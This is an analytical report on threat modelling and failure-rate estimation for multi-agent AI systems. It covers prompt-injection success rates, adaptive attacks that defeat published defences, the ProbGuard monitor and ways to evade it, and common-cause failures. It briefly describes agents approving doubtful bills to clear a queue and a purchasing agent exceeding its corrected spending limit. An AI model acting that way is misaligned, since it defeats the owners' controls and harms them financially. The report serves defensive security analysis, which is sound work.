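| Tool misuse | The paying agent splits a €15,000 bill in two, so neither payment needs a signature | No |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The reading agent gains the power to pay | Yes |
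| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | The maker of the office's PDF software ships a compromised update | No |
| Unexpected code execution | An attachment causes the reading agent to run a program | No |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a supplier's new bank stays in the checking agent's memory | Partly, as tampering with the register |
| Insecure communication between agents | An intruder puts a forged record in the queue | No |
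| Cascading failures | A misread amount passes through approval and payment | No |
| Exploitation of human trust | A manager signs because the checking agent's summary sounds certain | No |
| Rogue agents | The checking agent approves doubtful bills to clear the queue faster | No |

Eight of the ten entries are new. A fuller STRIDE exercise would have found some of them, including the forged record, since analysts must check every data store for tampering. It probably wouldn't have led anyone to ask about the manager, because no component breaks in that case.

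Most of the new threats also fit into STRIDE once someone has thought of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes an exercise in which students apply STRIDE to every element of a health-records system and then examine two threats that exist only because of its agent. In one, text in a hospital's note makes the agent request treatment authorisations for a list of patients, which the exercise classifies as elevation of privilege. In the other, a referral letter includes a different patient's data, which counts as information disclosure. STRIDE's categories covered both threats but did not prompt anyone to look for them.

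The Top 10 still leaves gaps. Suppose the reading agent corrects a misspelt supplier name to match the register, and the checking agent treats the match as evidence that the bill is genuine. Both agents have acted sensibly, but together they have disabled a check. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies a related omission in OWASP's longer guide, which did not model threats that arise only from coordination among individually safe agents. The guide also omitted the confusion that can arise when one agent works from text written by several agents with different roles.

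A list of the kinds of threat also doesn't show where in the system each one applies. "Insecure communication between agents" is one line in the table, but in a system of 1,000 agents it could apply to any of 499,500 pairs. The analyst still has to work out which pairs matter.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three AI-specific methods to the company system that reads customers' emails, then compared the results with OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications. Nine of the ten categories were relevant. Two methods found threats in four categories, and the third found threats in three, missing prompt injection. None found threats under "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than its job requires, or in four other categories, including supply-chain weaknesses. The researchers tested only one system and had to judge which threats matched which category, so the counts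 could easily differ elsewhere. But excessive agency is a basic concern for any agent, so it is worrying that three methods designed for AI missed it.

### Scoring sixteen frameworks

Nguyen and colleagues attempted a much broader comparison in March 2026. They work with Crew Scaler, an organisation applying for non-profit status, and wrote the study in response to a request for information from the US standards agency NIST.

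They began by compiling an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, covering topics from communication protocols to human approval. They then had a generative AI model propose threats for each component and explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the initial review, and the team removed or revised candidates that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. The final catalogue has 193 main items in nine categories.

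The team scored 16 security and governance frameworks against every item. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 meant a direct and specific remedy. A framework "covered" an item if it scored at least 2.

| Framework | Share of the 193 items covered |
|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic security documents | 65.3% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% |
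| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services staff | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% |
| Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines (lowest) | 6.2% |

Most of this coverage is shallow. Even OWASP's documents, which scored highest, offered a direct and specific remedy for only 28 items (14.5%). Some low scores are unsurprising, because several of the frameworks are governance documents that were never intended to catalogue attacks.

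Coverage was weakest for non-determinism, the category for threats that arise because agents don't behave the same way each time, with an average score of 1.231 across the frameworks. Since an uncovered item scores 1, at most about 23% of the scores in that category were 2 or higher. The next lowest averages were 1.340 for data leakage and 1.369 for the exploitation of trust between agents. Memory poisoning had the highest average, at 1.578. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weak coverage of non-determinism to frameworks that assume threats are deterministic, which is the first of the six assumptions behind the accounts office's original threat model.

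According to the study's abstract, no framework covers a majority of any single category. This cannot be right if OWASP's documents cover 65.3% of all the items, because they must then cover at least that share of the items in at least one category.

The catalogue has weaknesses that affect every percentage. One reviewer can check whether 1,700 suggestions are plausible, but cannot easily identify what the model missed. The source material also shaped the result. One of its ten parts was about an NVIDIA toolkit, and the catalogue includes detailed entries on reconfiguring NVIDIA chips. Other entries are ordinary cloud-computing faults, such as a loosened server health check, with an explanation of why many agents make the fault worse. Every item counts equally, so an obscure hardware problem affects the percentages as much as a major route for prompt injection. Five items received the minimum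 score for all 16 frameworks, but it is hard to imagine a specific remedy for one of them, a catch-all called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks".

Other research suggests that AI models are reasonably good at reproducing what experts already know. *AegisShield* (2025) describes a tool that generates three threats for each STRIDE category. In 14 of 15 case studies, at least half of its runs produced threats that closely resembled the ones experts had identified. The paper also warns that the depth and consistency of the descriptions can vary, and that biases in a model's training data could make it harder for the model to spot new threats. This limitation matters for a catalogue of multi-agent threats because many of them are new.

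The ranking is therefore more useful than the percentages. OWASP's documents are a sensible place for a company to start, and the poor scores for non-determinism fit what the frameworks contain. But "65.3% coverage" refers to one AI-assisted list, so a company following OWASP's advice wouldn't necessarily stop two-thirds of attacks.

### When someone else owns the other agent

All these frameworks sort threats by what goes wrong. Reid and colleagues first sort deployments by who governs the agents, because that determines who can respond to a threat. They define three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

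| Tier | Who governs | Basis for trust | Accounts-office example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | The reading, checking and paying agents |
| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules | The agreement and the shared infrastructure | A supplier's agent submits bills through a marketplace that binds both companies |
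| Open | No common authority | Verification, or no trust at all | An unknown sender's agent emails a bill |

In the singular tier, the company can read every agent's logs, test all the agents together and switch any of them off. When an agent belongs to someone else, the company can't inspect its design or see its records, and its owner may want a different outcome. Reid and colleagues advise companies in open environments to assume that any counterpart may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

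Even honest agents can misunderstand each other. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share a structured record for a coffee order, with quantity 18 and delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Fixed fields don't prevent this, because the two companies never agreed on what the fields meant.

Mistakes are also harder to undo across a boundary. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. Its owner corrects the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller has a deal, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

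A company can easily put its own system in the wrong tier. Reid and colleagues warn that systems designed to deal with human customers or suppliers may look singular when they no longer are. The accounts office's three agents, for example, have one owner, but if a supplier starts using an agent to write its invoices and answer queries, the system gains a fourth agent, which the company doesn't control. The company's diagram doesn't change, because it already shows the supplier as an outside party.

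The 2006 STRIDE scheme raises only spoofing and repudiation for outside parties, so the analyst would ask whether the supplier is genuine and whether it could later deny sending a bill. But a genuine supplier's agent could still pass on hostile text from elsewhere. Over hundreds of invoices, it could also gather information about what the checking agent approves. A better diagram would show the supplier's agent as a process, so that all six STRIDE questions apply, and record that the company can't answer most of them by itself.

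### Lists without likelihoods

These frameworks list what could go wrong but not how often it does. Huang advises teams to rank threats by likelihood and impact, but the layer-by-layer lists give no figures for either. Nguyen and colleagues state that their items are plausible lines of attack and not necessarily confirmed weaknesses in any product. They plan to sort the threats into those attackers already use, those supported by a demonstration or theoretical argument, and those that are only emerging. That would help, but it wouldn't show how likely each threat is, so a company with money for three defences still couldn't tell from a list of 193 threats which three to buy.

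But much of the missing information could never appear in a general catalogue because it depends on the system. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) reports risk scores for one research agent, measured across 22 threat scenarios, and warns that they are specific to that agent's configuration. Even for that agent, the automated judge that did some of the scoring agreed with people only 76.8% of the time. A company can still use measures that others have designed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, propose several that it could calculate from its own agents' records, including an "unsafe action rate" and the time it takes to contain an incident.

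The better defence of the lists is that a team has to name a threat before it can decide where to stop it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) first sets out seven threats, then refers back to them when placing controls and planning the evaluation. Without such a list, nobody could say which threat a control was for or notice that a threat had no control. This use doesn't require probabilities. The accounts office needs to know that a forged record could enter the queue before it can decide to authenticate the queue's messages, however often forgeries occur.

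Microsoft's approach also reduces the number of threats that need listing. A thousand agents could produce a wrongful payment by more routes than anyone can count, but in the accounts office every payment has to go through one gateway. If the company bans payments to unregistered accounts, a check at the gateway blocks every route to such a payment, including routes nobody thought of. The list is then most useful for harms that bypass the gateway, such as leaked purchase prices, or that look normal when they pass through it, such as the €15,000 bill split in two.

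Likelihood matters again when a control has drawbacks. The company could require a manager's signature on every payment, which would catch some errors but bring back much of the work the agents were meant to save. Microsoft ranks threats by impact alone but still uses likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare and severe failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. To decide whether €10,000 is the right threshold for a signature, the company needs a rough idea of how often the checking agent approves a bill it should have rejected, which none of the frameworks can supply.

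## Estimating how often one agent will fail

The company can test the checking agent to estimate how often it approves an invoice it should reject. Suppose a team sends the agent 1,000 forged invoices and it approves ten. The measured failure rate is 1%, but with only ten failures, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

If a forger could send only one invoice, the company might accept a 1% risk. A forger can usually send another.

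### From one attempt to a hundred

If an agent's failure rate is p, it withstands a single attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next, the agent withstands n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The attacker therefore gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1%, the agent withstands 100 attempts with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves the attacker a 63% chance.

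| Attempts | Attacker's chance if p = 1% | Attacker's chance if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Cutting the failure rate to a tenth helps only until the attacker makes ten times as many attempts. The formula also magnifies any error in the measured rate. If the true rate is 0.5%, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and if it is 1.8%, the chance is 84%.

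The company has some control over n. If the mail server blocks a sender after five rejected invoices, that sender's chance of success stays just under 5%. But attackers can spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of the Claude Fable 5.1 model, gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. Each recipient gets a single message, so nobody notices repeated attempts. At a 1% failure rate, the attacker can still expect about ten successes.

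### Why real attempts are not independent

The deterministic checking agent always approves the same ten of 1,000 differently worded forgeries. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of getting a forgery approved, because every repetition gets the same verdict. Sending 100 different wordings picked at random raises the chance to 65%.

Test results for real models also differ from the formula's predictions. In the table below, the "formula" column shows the chance of at least one success if all attempts, in every scenario, were independent and equally likely to succeed. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of the model's February 2026 system card, and the rest come from Anthropic's September card.

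| Model and setting | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, security firm's benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |
| Fable 5.1, web browsing | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9.1% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, mainly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all scenarios have a failure rate of 2% per attempt and the other half can't fail at all. The average rate is 1%, for which the formula predicts that 63% of scenarios will fail at least once in 100 attempts. The correct figure is 43%, because only the first half can fail and 87% of those scenarios will.

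An average failure rate can understate the risk to a company whose system resembles a weak scenario. In the Opus 5 coding test, the average was 2.68%, but 13 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts and 27 did not. A buyer can't tell from the average which group its own system resembles. The setting can matter even more than the scenario. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface.

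### The rate depends on the attacker

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to its responses, so the hundredth attempt can be much more likely to succeed than the first. The formula's estimate can then be far too low.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of the majority had found success rates near zero. Many of those evaluations reused fixed collections of attacks that had worked on earlier models. A defence can do well on such a collection because its designers have seen those attacks or similar ones.

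The September system card shows how much the attacker alone can change the result. Gray Swan, a security firm, makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves its attacks by trial and error. The firm trained one version against earlier Claude models, then ran it on newer ones in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later repeated the test with a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

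| Model | Attempts that succeeded: earlier attacker | Attempts that succeeded: stronger attacker | Scenarios breached by the stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 had the second-lowest rate in the first test and the highest in the second. A company that chose it over Fable 5.1 based on the first test would have made the wrong choice for the second, so a rate measured against one attacker may not even rank two products correctly against another.

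Fixed collections of attacks give much lower success rates. On a benchmark of 1,804 attacks taken from public competitions, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. The benchmark includes tasks other than coding, so it is only loosely comparable with Shade. Still, a buyer could read that Opus 5 fails 0.4%, 2.68% or 90.93% of the time, and each figure would be correct for its own test.

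Anthropic describes the stronger Shade test as highly permissive. The attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers typically don't know the system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are fair for an agent that a company has built privately, but weaker for an off-the-shelf product, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it unobserved. The true rate for most companies probably lies between the two tests' results, but nobody has a method for working out where.

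Extra safeguards help less than the drop in an attacker's average success rate suggests. The developer's detectors, which check material from tools for injected instructions, cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. At 18.21%, an attacker needs five or six attempts on average instead of about one, so the detectors are useful mainly where something else limits the number of attempts.

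Buyers often lack the figures for even this analysis. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in mid-2026, the one for Claude Opus 4.8 reported success rates for single and repeated attempts. The document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.

### When a test finds no failures

The company marked the threat of forged invoices as handled after its system rejected all 200 test forgeries. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three), which is 1.5% for 200 tests.

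The rule follows from the repeated-attempt formula. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run of n tests is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of runs of n tests.

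A team therefore needs about three million tests without a failure to support the claim that a failure rate is below one in a million. At ten seconds each, these would take one agent 347 days, though copies could run them in parallel. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the team needs about 4.7 million tests in total, with no second failure.

The upper bound of 3/n also assumes that every failure is detected. If an automated judge misses a quarter of them, n tests with no recorded failures support a bound of 4/n instead. The tests must also be independent. The web-browsing tests of Fable 5.1 covered 110 environments with ten attempts in each, and no attack succeeded with the developer's strongest safeguards turned on. Counting all 1,100 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.27%. But if an agent that resists one attempt in an environment will probably resist the other nine,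 the test is closer to 110 independent trials, and the bound is nearer 2.7%.

The hardest condition to meet is that the tests represent what the agent will face. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison discussed a public challenge in which people had made 6,000 failed attempts to hijack an AI assistant. By the rule of three, the success rate for attempts like those is probably below one in 2,000. Willison (2026) accepted that the way developers train their models seems to make prompt injection much harder, but pointed out that the 6,000 failures did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. He still advised against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

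An agent can also show no failures because the sample was filtered. When certain filters suspect a dangerous request, such as one about hacking, an older model answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the stronger Shade test, every successful attack was on the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the attack success rate for those requests. That bound doesn't cover how Fable 5.1 would have handled the requests sent to the older model, which may well have been the most dangerous.

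Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations. It regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test can be informative even if nothing goes wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting failures in a much larger deployment from near misses in a small test.

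An ordinary test runs each query once and records whether the model misbehaves. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is how often the model would misbehave if it answered the query many times. The checking agent might have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of approving one forgery and a one-in-a-billion chance of approving another. If it were tested once on each and rejected both, the results would not show this difference.

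The queries most likely to make the agent fail account for much of the risk. A larger deployment will usually include a worse query than any in the test, so the forecaster has to estimate how quickly the highest failure probability rises with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues assume a pattern suggested by extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums. If the worst query's failure probability is 10^−k, then k shrinks by the same ratio each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The following example uses invented figures.

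| Number of queries | k | Probability of failure on the worst query | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above it. They extend the line to make the forecast.

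The method also improves on the repeated-attempt formula by letting each query have its own probability of failure. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure.

They tested the method on attempts to get 2024 Claude models to give information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of set-ups, some with only 100 test queries, they report that 72% were, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the ones outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average.

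A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. An underestimate could lead a company to release something unsafe.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular answer or keyword, because a program can calculate that without sampling thousands of responses. A smaller experiment sampled full responses and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, its forecasts were correct about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

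The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones, that attackers do not adapt, and that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line. With so few points, one unusual query can tilt the line. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but the popular models they have in mind receive billions of queries a day, far more than in any deployment they checked.

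For the accounts office, the forecast is suited to planning for mistakes with honest invoices, since those suppliers aren't searching for wordings that confuse the agent. To prepare for fraud, the company also needs a search with an adaptive attacker. That search is less suited to planning for accidents, since it can turn up failures so rare that they would never happen by chance.

### Tasks with many steps

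A failure rate per invoice counts the agent's work on each invoice as a single event. Most agents take many steps, and the risk of failure at each step depends on what has already happened. A simple model of this is a Markov chain, which has a set of states and a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others. The next move depends only on the current state.

Suppose the checking agent is in one of three states. It is "safe" while it works with information that matches the supplier register, "at risk" once it has read an unregistered bank account, and in "breach" once it approves a payment to that account. Suppose also, using invented figures, that at each step a safe agent has a 2% chance of becoming at risk and otherwise stays safe, while an at-risk agent has a 10% chance of a breach and otherwise returns to safe.

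An agent that starts safe needs at least two steps to reach a breach. It can become at risk on the first step and fail on the second, with probability 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%. It can also stay safe for one step, become at risk on the second and fail on the third, with probability 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.196%. No other route leads to a breach within three steps, so the total probability is 0.396%.

Even a small risk per step adds up over a long task. In the same chain, the chance of a breach is 1.8% within ten steps, 18% within 100 and 86% within 1,000. An agent that handles one invoice and then clears its context is therefore much safer than one that works through a whole month's bills, even if the risk per step is the same.

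The chain also shows when to intervene. An agent already at risk has a 10.2% chance of a breach within three steps, about 26 times that of a safe agent. A monitor that detects which state the agent is in could warn a person or stop the agent before it approves anything.

### How ProbGuard works

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor of this kind. Setting it up takes three stages.

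First, a domain expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, so the monitor represents the whole house with three bits. The expert then marks the dangerous states as unsafe, which here means the one where the stove is on and the robot has been away too long.

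Next, the developers run the agent many times, translate each run into a sequence of states and count the moves between them. In the researchers' example, the agent moved from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 recorded moves, so the estimated probability is 16.85%. A move that never appears in a small sample may still be possible, so the software normally adds one to the count of every move that makes physical sense. If an agent had left a state ten times and never taken one of four possible exits, that exit would get a probability of 1/14 instead of zero.

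Finally, while the agent works, the monitor identifies the agent's current state and looks up the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe one. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt and lets it reconsider. With the threshold at 0.9, for example, a predicted 0.86 chance of staying safe triggers a warning.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The final column below, calculated from their results, shows how often the robot would have broken a safety rule if someone had cancelled tasks at random until it completed the same share of them.

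| Monitor setting | Tasks completed | Tasks with a safety violation | Violations under random cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 59.4% | 40.6% | – |
| Stop below 0.9 | 10.4% | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 20.3% | 5.2% | 13.9% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 41.1% | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 49.0% | 29.2% | 33.5% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 47.7% | 14.1% | 32.7% |

The strictest setting cut violations by 94%, but the robot completed only one task in ten. Cancelling tasks at random would have achieved much of that reduction. The warnings are more impressive, because they removed about two-thirds of the violations while the robot completed about 80% as many tasks as it did without them. It still broke a safety rule in one task in seven.

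The researchers also tested the monitor on a driving simulator, whose controls don't use a language model. It predicted the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. But at the threshold that gave the longest warning, 0.7, it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and the longest average warning was 15.84 seconds. However, the average warning was less than a second in three of the seven scenarios, including one where it was a hundredth of a second.

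### What the guarantee covers

ProbGuard comes with a statistical guarantee that, if developers collect enough runs, the learned chain's estimate of the chance of staying safe will be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Wang and colleagues work out the requirements for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. At these values, if developers repeated the whole process many times, at least 95% of their estimates would be within ten percentage points of the true value.

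This guarantee covers only the accuracy of the estimate, so the agent could still break rules often. A margin of ten points is also wide. If the monitor calculates a 92% chance of staying safe, the true figure could be 82%, which should have triggered a warning at a threshold of 90%. Such an estimate would be almost useless for the checking agent, whose chance of a breach within three steps is 0.396%.

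Narrowing the margin is expensive. The guarantee in its least demanding form needs 185 runs, which matches the standard formula ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²). With ε at 0.001, the same formula requires about 1.8 million. (The rule of three can put an upper bound of 0.1% on a failure rate after only 3,000 tests, but only if every one is clean.)

The form of the guarantee that covers only the monitored property needs between 185 and 1,016 runs, depending on the scenario. A stronger form needs between 530 and 100,000 for the household robot. The researchers used 30 runs per scenario. They say this is far too few for the guarantee to apply, and that they wanted to see whether the monitor was useful with a realistic amount of data. The results in the table are therefore experimental evidence without a formal guarantee.

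Even with enough runs, the guarantee holds only if the chosen states contain everything relevant to the agent's next move. A language model's context makes this doubtful. Suppose the checking agent reads a hostile note, returns to "safe" and keeps the note in its context. The next time it enters "at risk", its chance of a breach might be 30% instead of 10%, but the chain can't represent the difference. Adding "has read an unverified note" as another yes-or-no fact would fix this case, but only if someone thought to include it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by a poor choice of states.

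### When the estimate goes out of date

All the estimates so far are for one agent doing specific work under specific conditions. If any of these changes, the old runs are a sample from a different system.

A change in the mix of tasks can be enough to raise an agent's risk. Suppose the company starts accepting bills from new suppliers, so the checking agent comes across unregistered accounts more often, and its chance of entering the at-risk state rises from 2% to 10% per step. The chance of a breach within three steps then rises from 0.396% to 1.9%. If attackers also learn to write notes that raise the chance of a breach from an at-risk state to 50%, the chance of a breach within three steps becomes 9.5%, which is 24 times what the company measured, even though nobody has altered the agent.

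An attacker can also defeat the monitor without changing any of the probabilities it tracks. If the chosen facts include whether an account is registered but not whether an amount is plausible, a forger can use a registered account and inflate the amount, and the monitor will still report that the agent is safe.

The model can change without the company noticing. In the first Shade coding test, filters diverted 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1 to an older model. A company that had measured Fable 5.1's behaviour would mostly have been using the older model. Anthropic also had to correct results in earlier system cards because a changed default setting had turned on extended reasoning in tests labelled as running without it. The error went unnoticed through several publications.

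Companies can limit the damage from outdated failure rates by recording the model version, settings, tasks and attacker used in each measurement, and measuring again when any of these change. Attackers can change their methods without warning, so companies also have to monitor the live system. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which could show that failures are becoming more likely before one occurs. ProbGuard learns its probabilities beforehand and doesn't update them while the agent is working, though its developers list live updates as future work.

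### Why the method does not stretch to many agents

A small chain can describe one agent with three states. To describe several agents, an analyst has to record each agent's state, because "reading agent at risk, others safe" calls for a different response from "paying agent at risk, others safe". With three states each, three agents have 3³ = 27 joint states, ten have 59,049, and 100 have about 5 × 10^47.

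Three states are also very few. Five yes-or-no facts about one agent give up to 32 states, the largest number for which Wang and colleagues report the monitor's running time. Ten such agents can have about 10^15 joint states. The developers would have to observe the system often enough in each relevant state to estimate what happens next, and most of those states would never come up in testing.

One agent's output is another's input, so the checking agent's chance of becoming at risk depends on what the reading agent has just done. If the company gave each agent its own chain and combined the results, it would leave out this dependence. Combining failure rates also has problems when agents share weaknesses.

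If the agents are identical, an analyst can count how many are in each state instead of tracking each agent separately. Ten agents with three states each have 59,049 joint states but only 66 possible sets of counts, and 1,000 such agents have about 500,000 sets of counts. This works only if the agents are interchangeable, and copies of one design are no longer interchangeable once they have read different things. The counts also don't show which agents can send messages to which others.

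## When several agents fail together

The accounts office could add a second checking agent and pay an invoice only if both agents approve it. Whether this is worth the money depends on how often the two agents miss the same bad invoice, which their separate failure rates don't show.

### Chains and parallel checks

In a chain, a failure in any part breaks the task. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reading agent mishandles 2% of invoices, the checking agent 5% and the paying agent 1%. If errors are unrelated, the office handles an invoice correctly with probability 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 92.2%. It fails on the other 7.8%, a higher failure rate than that of any single agent.

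Parts work in parallel when they do the same job and the system fails only if all of them fail. Two checking agents are in parallel for bad invoices, because one rejection stops the payment. If each misses 5% of bad invoices, multiplying the rates gives 0.25%, or one in 400. For honest invoices the same two agents form a chain, since either can wrongly reject one. If each wrongly rejects 2% of honest invoices, the pair will reject nearly 4%.

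Multiplying the two agents' miss rates is valid only if their failures are independent. In general, the chance that both miss a bad invoice is the first agent's miss rate times the second's miss rate *on the invoices the first has missed*. If the second agent misses all of those, bad invoices get through 5% of the time, the same as with the first agent alone.

### When half the misses have a shared cause

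In a common-cause failure, several components fail together for a shared reason. The simplest way to include this in a calculation is the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of each component's failures that come from the shared cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, explains that the model assumes every component in the group fails when that cause occurs. According to the textbook *Risk Assessment*, the safety standard IEC 61508 suggests this model.

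Suppose beta is one half for the two checking agents, perhaps because both tend to accept a certain style of forged credit note. The shared cause then makes both agents miss 2.5% of bad invoices. Each also misses 2.5% for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0625% of the time. In total, both agents miss about 2.56% of bad invoices, about ten times the figure for independent agents. A forger who sends randomly chosen wordings would need about 39 attempts on average to get one past both agents, instead of 400.

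| Arrangement (invented figures) | Bad invoices that get through |
|---|---|
| Two agents, each missing 5%, independent | 0.25% |
| Two agents, each missing 5%, half of misses shared | 2.56% |
| Three agents, each missing 5%, half of misses shared | 2.50% |
| Two agents, each missing 2.5%, half of misses shared | 1.27% |
| Two agents, each missing 5%, a tenth of misses shared | 0.70% |

A third agent barely helps, because it misses the same 2.5% that the other two both miss. Reducing the overlap from a half to a tenth helps more than halving each agent's miss rate does.

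Nuclear risk studies have addressed this problem since 1975, according to *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, a 2018 report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Plants have spare safety equipment in case one unit fails, but a poor maintenance process can disable the spare as well. After a failure, plant operators have often argued that the spare was safe because it passed a test, or because small parts such as springs and relay contacts differed between the units. The NRC doesn't accept a successful test as evidence that the shared risk is absent, and it objects that arguments about parts often ignore the organisational failing behind the fault. A company could make the same mistake by relying on two checking agents from different developers when both work from the same badly written instructions.

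### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a way to make software reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The idea came from hardware, where spare components work well because parts wear out independently. A later NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, points out that this reasoning doesn't automatically apply to software, which fails because of design mistakes.

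John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to examine radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified anti-missile system. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

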